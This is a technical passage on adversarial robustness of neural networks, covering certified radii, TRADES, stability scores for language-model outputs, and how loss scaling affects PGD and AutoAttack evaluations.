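For cross-entropy, ℓ₀ is ln 2. The formula gives very small radii for the networks in the table. Even an image with zero loss would get a radius of at most 0.693/85.2 = 0.008 on the ordinary network and 0.075 on the last one. Both figures may be too large, because the true L may be higher than the largest gradient found on the test images.

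The linear classifier used earlier shows how much precision is lost by using cross-entropy. Its steepest loss slope under an ℓ∞ limit is ‖w‖₁.

| w | Loss at x | L | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.1) | 0.621 | 0.3 | 0.241 | 0.5 |
| (2, −1) | 0.201 | 3 | 0.164 | 0.5 |
| (20, −10) | 0.0000003 | 30 | 0.023 | 0.5 |

The certified radius depends on the classifier's confidence, although the true radius does not. In this example, the certified radius is never more than half the true radius, because the loss curve flattens as the margin grows while L reflects the curve's steepest part. Finlay and Oberman therefore recommend using the negative of the margin as the loss, which is the largest wrong score minus the true score. Then ℓ₀ is 0, and the certified radius for this classifier is 1.5/3 = 0.5, which equals the true radius.

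Small gradients alone don't make a network robust, because the radius in the formula also depends on the clean loss. If training shrinks L but also brings the clean loss closer to ℓ₀, the radius may not grow. A ten-class network that gives every class nearly the same probability has a loss near ln 10, which is above ln 2, so its certified radius is zero even if its gradients are tiny.

They get a tighter bound by using the gradient at x and adding ω(ε), the largest error that the first-order estimate can make anywhere for perturbations of size ε. An image is safe at radius ε if

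loss at x + ε · ‖∇ₓ loss‖_q + ω(ε) < ℓ₀

where q denotes the dual norm. For the classifier with w = (2, −1), the gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 0.547, and ω(ε) is at most 1.125ε², because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score never exceeds 1/4. The condition then holds up to ε = 0.46, even with cross-entropy, compared with 0.164 from L alone.

Nobody can compute L or ω exactly for deep networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate both from samples, much as CLEVER does. The next table gives average ℓ2 distances on CIFAR-10 for the margin-based loss. The gradient penalty adds the squared length of the loss gradient to the training loss.

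| Training | Clean error | Estimated bound from L | Estimated bound from gradient and ω | Smallest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 0.006 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 16.3% | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 0.1 | 8.0% | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 1 | 20.3% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The second bound is closer to the error that attacks caused for every network except the ordinary one, but neither bound is guaranteed to hold. For a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, the second bound limited the error at that radius to 16.0%, but attacks raised it to 16.8%. In the ℓ∞ norm, the bound from L was useless because it allowed 100% error at every radius.

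Finlay and Oberman describe the gradient penalty as competitive with adversarial training. That is reasonable at 2/255, where the error under attack was 18.5% with the penalty and 16.8% with adversarial training. At 8/255 the gap was wider, with errors of 58.7% and 46.0%. However, the network trained with the penalty made fewer errors on clean images and took less than half as long to train.

### Algorithmic robustness and generalisation

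A limit on how much the loss varies can also be used to predict how well a classifier will do on new data. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of labelled inputs into N cells before training. They call a training algorithm robust if the losses at a training example and any other point in the same cell differ by at most Δ. They write K for N, ε for Δ, and δ for a failure probability, which is called β below.

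If the loss never exceeds M and the training set contains n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − β

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ Δ + M·√((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/β)) / n)

The two terms bound two sources of error. The loss on a new point can differ from the loss on a training example in the same cell by at most Δ. The training set can also contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others, and the second term bounds this imbalance.

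If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, cells of width γ give Δ = Lγ. Suppose an algorithm trains a linear classifier on two inputs, each between 0 and 1, with ‖w‖₁ at most 3, so the loss is at most 3.05. With a million examples and β = 0.05, the bound is as follows.

| Cell width | Cells, counting both labels | Δ | Second term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
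| 0.02 | 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Smaller cells reduce the variation within each cell but need more data to fill them. Splitting each pixel's range in half already gives about 10²³⁶ cells for a 784-pixel MNIST digit, so a uniform grid cannot give a useful bound for images. The theorem is more promising when the data occupy only a small part of the input space. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) develops versions that take the data into account.

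Unlike classification robustness, this property only requires the loss to stay close to its value at the training example, even if that value is high. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same output has Δ = 0 when each cell contains only one label. Its training loss is a very good predictor of its expected loss, but both are high.

Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it has a weaker form of robustness, and conclude that robustness is fundamental to learning. The weaker form only requires the average loss on most new samples to be close to, or below, the training loss. This is nearly a restatement of generalisation and doesn't involve small perturbations, so the theorem doesn't imply that a classifier must resist adversarial examples to do well on new data. For example, the standard ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues tested for PRBench is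 accurate on new images but has no accuracy left under AutoAttack. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) also notes that a model that generalises well may not come from a robust algorithm in Xu and Mannor's original sense.

### A quadratic upper bound for training

The 2δ bound treats every logit change as if it were in the worst direction. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the direction. If d is the vector of logit changes and ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at x, then

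loss at x + r ≤ loss at x + ∇·d + ¼‖d‖₂²

The last term bounds the effect of curvature. The matrix of second derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits equals the matrix of first derivatives of the softmax. Its norm is at most 1/2, and the factor of 1/2 in Taylor's theorem reduces this bound to 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the norm approaches 1/2 when two classes have probabilities near 1/2 and the rest are near zero, so no smaller constant would work for every output.

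In the first example of a perturbed photograph, the logits moved from (2, 1, −1) to (1.2, 1.5, −1), and the loss rose from 0.349 to 0.900. The logit change d is (−0.8, 0.5, 0), ∇·d is 0.365 and ¼‖d‖₂² is 0.223, so the quadratic bound on the new loss is 0.937. The Lipschitz bounds are 1.68 with the ℓ2 constant and 1.95 with the ℓ∞ constant. For very large logit changes, the quadratic bound is looser than the Lipschitz bounds, because its quadratic term grows faster than a linear one.

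You and Lee use the bound as a training loss in place of the ordinary loss on adversarial examples. An existing attack still chooses the perturbation r, and training minimises the bound at r. This also penalises large logit changes that do not raise the loss much. But the bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, so it does not limit the highest loss in the ball if the attack missed a worse perturbation.

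The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The first method uses ten gradient steps to find each perturbation, and the others, all variants of FGSM, use one.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary loss | Clean accuracy, quadratic bound | AutoAttack, ordinary loss | AutoAttack, quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.53 | 80.24 | 48.33 | 49.91 |
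| N-FGSM | 81.21 | 80.76 | 45.17 | 47.00 |
| FGSM-CKPT | 90.02 | 87.63 | 37.22 | 41.53 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48 | 80.45 | 48.41 | 48.35 |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32 | 71.13 | 43.34 | 38.48 |

The bound improved accuracy under AutoAttack for three of these methods, barely changed it for FGSM-PGI and considerably reduced it for FGSM-RS. You and Lee attribute the drop to the poor perturbations that FGSM-RS finds, since smoothing the loss around misleading examples may not help elsewhere. They also tried switching gradually from the quadratic bound to the ordinary loss during training. With PGD, this gave 82.78% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, both higher than with the ordinary loss alone.

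The bound improved accuracy under AutoAttack in both of You and Lee's comparisons, but each gain was smaller than the difference between the two baselines. N-FGSM with the ordinary loss reached 45.17% in the main comparison and 48.98% in the second, at the same radius. TRADES without the bound reached 50.16%, slightly more than PGD with it, but took about a third longer to train.

The improvement also shrinks as the radius grows. For PGD training it was 2.1 percentage points at 4/255, 1.7 at 8/255, 1.4 at 12/255 and 0.7 at 16/255. You and Lee expected this, because larger perturbations tend to move the logits further and so widen the difference between the quadratic bound and the actual loss.

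## Measuring change between two predictions without a label

Computing a loss gap requires the true label. Without it, a developer can still compare the prediction at x with the prediction at x + r. The training method TRADES uses this comparison, as do several stability measures for language models.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), who introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the adversarial risk, which they call robust error, into two parts. Natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that some allowed perturbation pushes across the decision boundary. Then

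robust error = natural error + boundary error

Since r = 0 is an allowed perturbation, every misclassified input counts towards the robust error. A correctly classified input counts only if the predicted class changes somewhere in its ball. No input belongs to both groups, so the robust error is the sum of their shares. In the ten-image example used earlier, the adversarial risk of 40% consists of 10% natural error and 30% boundary error.

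Reducing one part can increase the other. In an example from the paper, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches every ε.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The error-free classifier has the higher robust error because the true label changes inside every ball, as it did for parity. So the example does not show that accuracy and robustness must conflict when the classes are far apart.

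### The TRADES objective

TRADES replaces the natural error and the boundary error with smooth surrogates. Let p(x) be the list of class probabilities at x. The network's parameters θ solve

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ −ln p_y(x) + β · max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) ]

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

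KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

The weight β sets how much the change in the prediction counts relative to the clean loss. Recent papers that use this form of TRADES include *SORA* (2026), with β = 6, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), with β = 5.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 1/λ for β and used the cross-entropy between the two predictions, −Σ p_i ln q_i, where the later papers use the divergence. The cross-entropy exceeds the divergence by the entropy of the clean prediction, −Σ p_i ln p_i. This entropy does not depend on r, so the same perturbation maximizes both.

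The choice between cross-entropy and divergence affects what the penalty guarantees. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a penalty of their type is an upper bound on the boundary error, because it is at least 1 whenever the class changes. Cross-entropy can provide such a bound, since it is at least ln 2 when two predictions favour different classes. The divergence cannot, because it can be close to zero when the class changes. For example, it is only 0.0008 when (0.51, 0.49) becomes (0.49, 0.51). Zhang and colleagues describe their extension to more than two classes as a heuristic.

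Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show the effect of β. The figures are percentages, and the attack is 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. A stronger attack could only raise the figures in the last two columns.

| β | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 42.3 | 55.3 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

On MNIST, the same increase in β cost only a quarter of a percentage point in natural accuracy, probably because the task is easier.

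In 2019 these methods gave the best results available. A larger network trained with β = 6 had a natural accuracy of 84.92% and an accuracy of 56.61% under PGD, while the network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% and 47.04%. TRADES also came first among about 2,000 submissions to the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. When the TRADES network was later tested with AutoAttack, its accuracy under attack fell to 53.08%. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) raised this to 54.28% by strengthening the penalty on large weights, so a minor training setting can matter as much as a new method. By July 2026, the most robust model in this RobustBench category, a much larger network, had a natural accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, according to *VanillaBench*.

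### The divergence as an expected rise in loss

The KL divergence from the clean to the perturbed prediction is itself a change in cross-entropy loss, averaged over labels drawn from the clean prediction. Write p for p(x) and q for p(x + r). If the label is i, the loss rises from −ln p_i to −ln q_i. Drawing the label i with probability p_i gives an expected rise of

Σ p_i · (−ln q_i + ln p_i) = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i) = KL(p ‖ q)

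For the linear classifier with w = (2, −1), the worst perturbation at ε = 0.2 changed the prediction from (0.818, 0.182) to (0.711, 0.289).

| Label | Probability of drawing it | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.818 | 0.201 | 0.341 | +0.140 |
| Negative | 0.182 | 1.701 | 1.241 | −0.460 |

The expected change is 0.818 × 0.140 − 0.182 × 0.460, or about 0.030. This is much smaller than the loss gap of 0.140 for the true label, because the fall in loss for the other label offsets most of the rise.

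For very small perturbations, the rises and falls cancel to first order, and only the curvature of the loss contributes to the divergence. Halving a small perturbation therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter, but the loss gap only to about half. In the example, the divergence equals the true loss gap minus the first-order estimate (0.1397 − 0.1095, or about 0.030).

The attack in TRADES can't start at r = 0. The divergence there is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the input before running PGD.

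### From a divergence to a limit on probabilities

Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a limit on how far probabilities can move. For any class, or any set of classes,

|change in probability| ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q) / 2)

In the example, the limit is √(0.030/2) = 0.123, and the actual change is 0.107. If the highest divergence in the ball is at most 2δ², no class probability changes by more than δ, so the classifier has standard robustness for that δ. For δ = 0.10, this threshold is 0.02.

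The predicted class also cannot change if the limit is less than half the difference between the two highest probabilities. Here half the difference is 0.318, well above the limit of 0.123. As with the loss gap, this guarantee requires knowing the highest divergence in the ball, which PGD might not find.

The inequality can be much looser than in this example. If a class falls from a probability of 0.01 to one in ten billion, the divergence is 0.174 and Pinsker's limit is 0.295, although the probability has changed by only 0.01. With many classes, the contributions from such small probabilities can add up. *THAT* (2021) argues that classes with near-zero probability dominate the TRADES penalty when there are many of them, and compares the networks' internal features instead. Suppose the top class keeps a probability of 0.9 while 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. If half of those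 1,000 classes become 1.9 times as likely and the other half a tenth as likely, the divergence is 0.083. That is more than if the top class had fallen to 0.75 and the others had risen in proportion.

### Why TRADES still needs labels

Like standard robustness, a divergence compares the classifier only with itself. A classifier that gives "dog" a probability of 0.999 for every input, including photographs of cats, therefore has zero divergence in every ball.

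TRADES therefore keeps the labelled term. Zhang and colleagues note that, in the example where the label switches every ε, the solution approaches the classifier that always answers "positive" as β grows, and the one that is always right as β shrinks to zero.

The penalty can discourage a change that improves the prediction. Suppose the true label in the linear example is negative, so the prediction of (0.818, 0.182) is wrong. The perturbation with the highest divergence still lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.9, but this now reduces the loss from 1.701 to 1.241. The penalty discourages this change, and only the labelled term pushes the clean prediction towards the right class.

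Zhang and colleagues point out that because the penalty doesn't require a label, developers can also compute it on unlabelled images, which are usually easier to collect, and use them alongside a smaller labelled set.

### Language models and the loss of a whole response

A language model reads a prompt and produces a probability for every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Each step is a classification in which the vocabulary supplies the classes. As Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) explain in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

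loss of a response = sum of the losses of its tokens

Small changes in per-token loss add up over a long response. If an edit to the prompt raises the loss of each token in a 100-token response by 0.05, the total loss rises by 5, and the model becomes about 148 times less likely to produce that exact response.

The divergence between the two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the token divergences, averaged over responses the model would write for the original prompt. If each of 100 tokens contributes 0.001, the total is 0.1. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in any one next-token probability to 0.022, but it allows the probability that the whole response has some property, such as recommending a particular medicine, to change by up to 0.224.

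Maloyan (2026) notes in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that even a tight limit of this kind can allow a large relative change in a response's probability. For instance, the probability can rise 100-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, at a divergence of only 0.0095.

### What replaces the ε-ball

Text consists of discrete tokens, so an adversary cannot add 0.03 to a word. Maloyan still uses a ball but defines it with a distance between texts, and lists three such distances.

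| Distance | How to measure it | Typical ε | Changes that count as small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | number of positions where the tokens differ, for texts of equal length | 1 to 5 | substituted tokens |
| Levenshtein | fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other | 1 to 10 | typos, short insertions |
| Semantic | 1 minus the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings | 0.05 to 0.2 | paraphrases |

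An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. A paraphrase can be far from the original text in Levenshtein distance but close in semantic distance. Semantic distance depends on the embedding model, so Maloyan recommends using the same model when comparing results.

Another option is to perturb the embeddings that the language model itself computes from the prompt. This restores the ordinary ε-ball and makes gradients available, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any actual text.

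A small edit can also change the right answer. Replacing one number turns "Is 17 prime?" into "Is 18 prime?", and a model that gives the same answer to both is stable but wrong about one of them. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this problem with altered images of digits. It is harder to avoid in text, where a single edit can reverse the meaning.

Checking every neighbour is rarely possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt has about a million neighbours that differ in one token and about 475 billion that differ in exactly two. Evaluators therefore test a sample, which may not include the most harmful edit.

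### A stability score for generated text

Maloyan's score for generated text compares next-token distributions. The evaluator records the model's response to the original prompt x, usually by taking the most probable token at each step. Then, at every position t in that response, the evaluator computes the next-token distribution after x and after the edited prompt x′. Both computations use the same preceding tokens from the recorded response (teacher forcing). Otherwise, one early difference in wording would make all later positions incomparable.

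If D_t is the divergence between the two distributions at position t, and the response has T tokens, then

stability = E over x of [ 1 − max over x′ in the ball of (D₁ + … + D_T) / T ]

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. Unlike the KL divergence, it is symmetric. With base-2 logarithms it never exceeds 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means none of the distributions changed. For the pair (0.818, 0.182) and (0.711, 0.289), the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.011, which would give a one-token response a score of 0.989.

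Averaging over tokens can hide a decisive change. Suppose a 50-token answer begins with "Yes", and the edit makes the model certain to begin with "No". If the other 49 distributions are unchanged when "Yes" is kept as the first token, the average divergence is 1/50 and the score is 0.98, although the answer has reversed. For this reason, and because the score is computed along only one of the many possible responses, Pinsker's inequality does not directly limit how much more likely an undesirable response can become. Maloyan leaves finding such a limit as an open problem.

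For systems that return a decision, such as a grade or a yes-or-no verdict, Maloyan uses a simpler measure, the share of prompts whose decision stays the same throughout the ball. This measure of robustness compares a model only with its own prediction. If a fixed program extracts the verdict from a response, the verdict is at least as stable as the response, because identical responses give identical verdicts.

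Maloyan tried both measures on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with 20 prompts and five harmless edits of each, such as inserting a word or changing punctuation. The stability score averaged 0.115 and ranged from 0.005 to 0.540. Only 5% of the edited prompts produced exactly the same response as the original prompt.

These figures make the model look less stable than it probably is. The experiment let the model write each response independently, without the teacher forcing the definition requires. After the first difference in wording, the experiment was comparing positions in two different sentences, so the score largely reflects how early the responses diverged. The 5% figure has a similar weakness, because a response counts as different even if only one word was replaced by a synonym. But the experiment used only the 20 most probable tokens at each position and only five edits per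 prompt, both of which tend to make the score too high.

### Perturbations that pass through reasoning steps

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study how a perturbation of the prompt's embedding carries through these steps. They model reasoning as applying one function f repeatedly. At each step, f takes the prompt x and the previous internal state h and returns the next state. The state starts at zero.

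They assume that f is Lipschitz in both arguments. If two states differ by a distance a and two prompts differ by a distance b, the next states differ by at most γa + Cb. They also assume that γ is below 1, so that differences in the state shrink from step to step. Their letters differ from those used here, since they write δ for the perturbation and ε for the output change. In the present notation, their bound after K steps is

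output change ≤ ( A·γ^K + C·(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ) ) · ‖r‖

where A is the largest output change after the first step, divided by ‖r‖. The first term is what remains of the initial difference. The second accumulates because the model reads the perturbed prompt again at every step. As K grows, the bound approaches C‖r‖/(1 − γ). If an output change of up to δ is acceptable, any perturbation up to δ(1 − γ)/C is therefore safe in the limit. With γ = 0.8, C = 1 and δ = 0.5, this radius is 0.1.

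The bound does not support either of Wang and colleagues' conclusions, that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a perturbation and that it can never eliminate it. The bound falls with K only if A is above C/(1 − γ). But both runs start from the same state, so the first step can change the output by at most C‖r‖, and A cannot exceed C. With γ = 0.8 and C = 1, applying their assumption step by step allows a change of ‖r‖ after one step, 1.8‖r‖ after two and 2.44‖r‖ after three, rising towards 5‖r‖. The guarantee therefore weakens with every step. It is also only an upper limit, so it cannot prove that any effect must remain.

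Their check that γ is below 1 is also weak. They fitted γ to data by treating the upper bound as an equality and obtained values from 0.014 to 0.896, but such a fit does not test whether f satisfies the Lipschitz assumption.

The measurements are more informative than the theorem. Wang and colleagues gave four models the same questions with 11 to 29 different instruction prompts and recorded how much the final answers varied. Their measure, output fluctuation, is the entropy of the answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of prompts, so it is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they all differ. MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options.

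| Model | MATH accuracy | MATH fluctuation | GPQA accuracy | GPQA fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 14.2% | 0.475 | 17.5% | 0.509 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 45.8% | 0.366 | 26.6% | 0.467 |
| Llama3.1-8b, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 0.158 | 28.5% | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-8b | 77.2% | 0.097 | 37.3% | 0.214 |

The fluctuation on GPQA cannot reach 1 if every answer is one of four letters. With the 11 prompts used for Llama2-7b, the maximum is about 0.58, so the model's fluctuation of 0.509 is close to what random guessing would give.

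Fluctuation tended to be higher for questions whose prompts were further apart in embedding space, with a correlation of 0.62. When Wang and colleagues told the models to use between 1 and 16 steps, fluctuation fell with the number of steps and then levelled off. This is evidence that longer reasoning can make answers more consistent, though the theorem does not explain why.

The more accurate models also gave more consistent answers, partly because of how fluctuation is measured. Fluctuation tends to fall as accuracy rises, because correct answers to a question agree with each other, while wrong answers can differ.

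## Comparing models by how much their loss rises

A network's loss depends partly on the overall size of its logits, which has no effect on its decisions. So if an attack raises one network's loss by 0.05 and another's by 0.19, the first network is not necessarily more robust.

### One perturbation at three scales

As with the linear classifier's weights, multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant changes the loss but not the decisions, because the logits stay in the same order. With two classes and a margin of m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and multiplying the logits by ten changes it to ln(1 + e^(−10m)).

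The table shows two perturbations of an input with logits (2, 0), where the first class is the true one. One moves the logits to (1, 0), which leaves the prediction correct, and the other moves them to (0, 1), which makes the prediction wrong.

| Logits multiplied by | Loss before | Rise, prediction still correct | Rise, prediction now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.046 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.186 | 1.186 |
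| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |

If the prediction stays correct, the rise in loss peaks at 0.188, when the logit multiplier is about 0.88. If the perturbation crosses the decision boundary, a larger multiplier always makes the rise larger, and at large multipliers the rise is roughly proportional to the multiplier.

The problem remains when we average over images. Suppose the loss rises as it did under the first perturbation for nine images and as it did under the second for one, so robust accuracy is 90% at every scale. The average rise is 0.056 with the smallest logits, 0.286 with the original ones and 1.000 with the largest. If all ten predictions stayed correct, the network with the largest logits would have the lowest average rise. We therefore cannot correct for scale by assuming that confident networks always look more robust or always look less robust.

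### When the gradient vanishes

The scale of the logits also affects how well an attack can search. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

∇ₓ loss = −(1 − p_y)·∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i·∇ₓz_i

When the true class has a probability p_y close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is every term in the gradient. In exact arithmetic this would not hinder an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But computers usually run networks in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. With two classes, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so the first term becomes 0 and the gradient no longer includes information about how to lower the true logit. At a margin of about 100, the other probability rounds to 0, and the whole gradient is zero.

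Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published CIFAR-10 network. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the logits left every decision unchanged but restored the gradients and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

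On the full test set, a cross-entropy attack reduced this network's accuracy only slightly, from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. A combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The cross-entropy attack therefore found new errors on fewer than 2% of the images, although at least 41% had one within the radius. Measuring the loss gap with the same attack would probably have shown almost no gap, for the same reason.

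### When the gradient changes direction

With three or more classes, rescaling the logits also changes the direction of the gradient. For the cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and −1, "dog" receives 88% of the gradient's weight on the wrong classes, and "fox" receives 12%. If we multiply the logits by ten, "dog" receives nearly all of it. If we divide them by ten, the split is 55% to 45%. Cross-entropy thus acts like a margin loss against the leading wrong class when the logits are large, and weights the wrong classes more evenly when they are small.

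This can reverse a ranking of models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) compares GAIRAT, which gives more weight during training to images near the decision boundary, with two other methods. One is standard adversarial training, and the other is "friendly" adversarial training, which uses perturbations that only just cause an error. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. The figures for the original logits come from the papers that introduced the methods.

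| Training | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 10 during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

GAIRAT leads by seven points with the original logits. If we take the lower figure for each method, GAIRAT comes last, almost three points behind the others. A longer attack with five random starts gave the same reversal. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the reversal to stronger gradients at the larger scale. But PGD's ℓ∞ step doesn't depend on the gradient's length unless rounding has made the gradient zero, so the change in the gradient's direction is a more likely explanation.

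Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, found that accuracy under PGD also varied on a TRADES network when they multiplied its logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. To remedy this, they put cosines instead of logits into the attack's cross-entropy loss. Apart from a constant, each logit is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the image's feature vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Multiplying the weights by a constant does not change the cosine.

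However, the class with the highest cosine is not always the one the network predicts. Suppose the feature vector has length 1, the weight vectors of two classes have lengths 3 and 1, and the cosines are 0.5 and 0.8. The logits are then 1.5 and 0.8, so the network predicts the first class even though the second has the higher cosine. The attack no longer depends on scale, but the input that maximises its loss may not be one the network misclassifies.

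### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein keep the logits and divide the margin by another difference between logits. If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the cat photograph, this loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = −0.333. After the perturbation that moved the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and −1, it is 0.3/2.5 = 0.12. Multiplying all the logits by ten or adding a constant to all of them changes neither value. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction and is positive only for a wrong one, so its sign shows whether the prediction is correct, as the sign of a margin does.

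The DLR loss is useful for finding errors, but a rise in it does not measure how much of the margin an attack has removed. If the "fox" logit in the example fell from −1 to −8, the DLR loss would rise from −0.333 to −0.1, although the margin would still be 1. The loss also requires at least three classes.

A targeted version replaces the largest other logit with that of a chosen wrong class, and replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without the second change, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target ranked third, so the attack would have nothing to improve.

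They also developed Auto-PGD, a search that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. The next table gives the average robust accuracy of 43 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Every attack used 100 steps and five starts, and a lower figure means a stronger attack.

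| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the plain margin or DLR lowered average accuracy under attack by four to five and a half points, while the better search lowered it by at most two. DLR was only slightly better than the margin on average, but on one network the margin attack left 21 points more accuracy than the DLR attack, and DLR was never more than 5 points worse. The choice of loss made little difference on networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations.

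### AutoAttack

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after all four of its attacks. The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and the second is Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so hidden or vanishing gradients do not affect it.

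The table shows why Croce and Hein combined such different methods. It gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, at an ℓ∞ radius of either 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
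| Network from the rescaling experiment | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Network trained with a substitute for softmax cross-entropy | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Network with discontinuous outputs | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the first two networks, the attack using cross-entropy comes within about two points of the combined result. On the fourth, it misses almost every error, so by that attack alone the network would look like the most robust of the five. On the fifth, gradients are of little use because the outputs change in jumps. FAB finds no errors on that network, and Square Attack does best.

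In tests on 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the figure in the network's original paper in all but one case, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences but do not claim that it finds every error.

### The leading CIFAR-10 figures in 2026

In April 2026, the first-ranked model on RobustBench at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its developers trained a very large convolutional network with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the model first in June.

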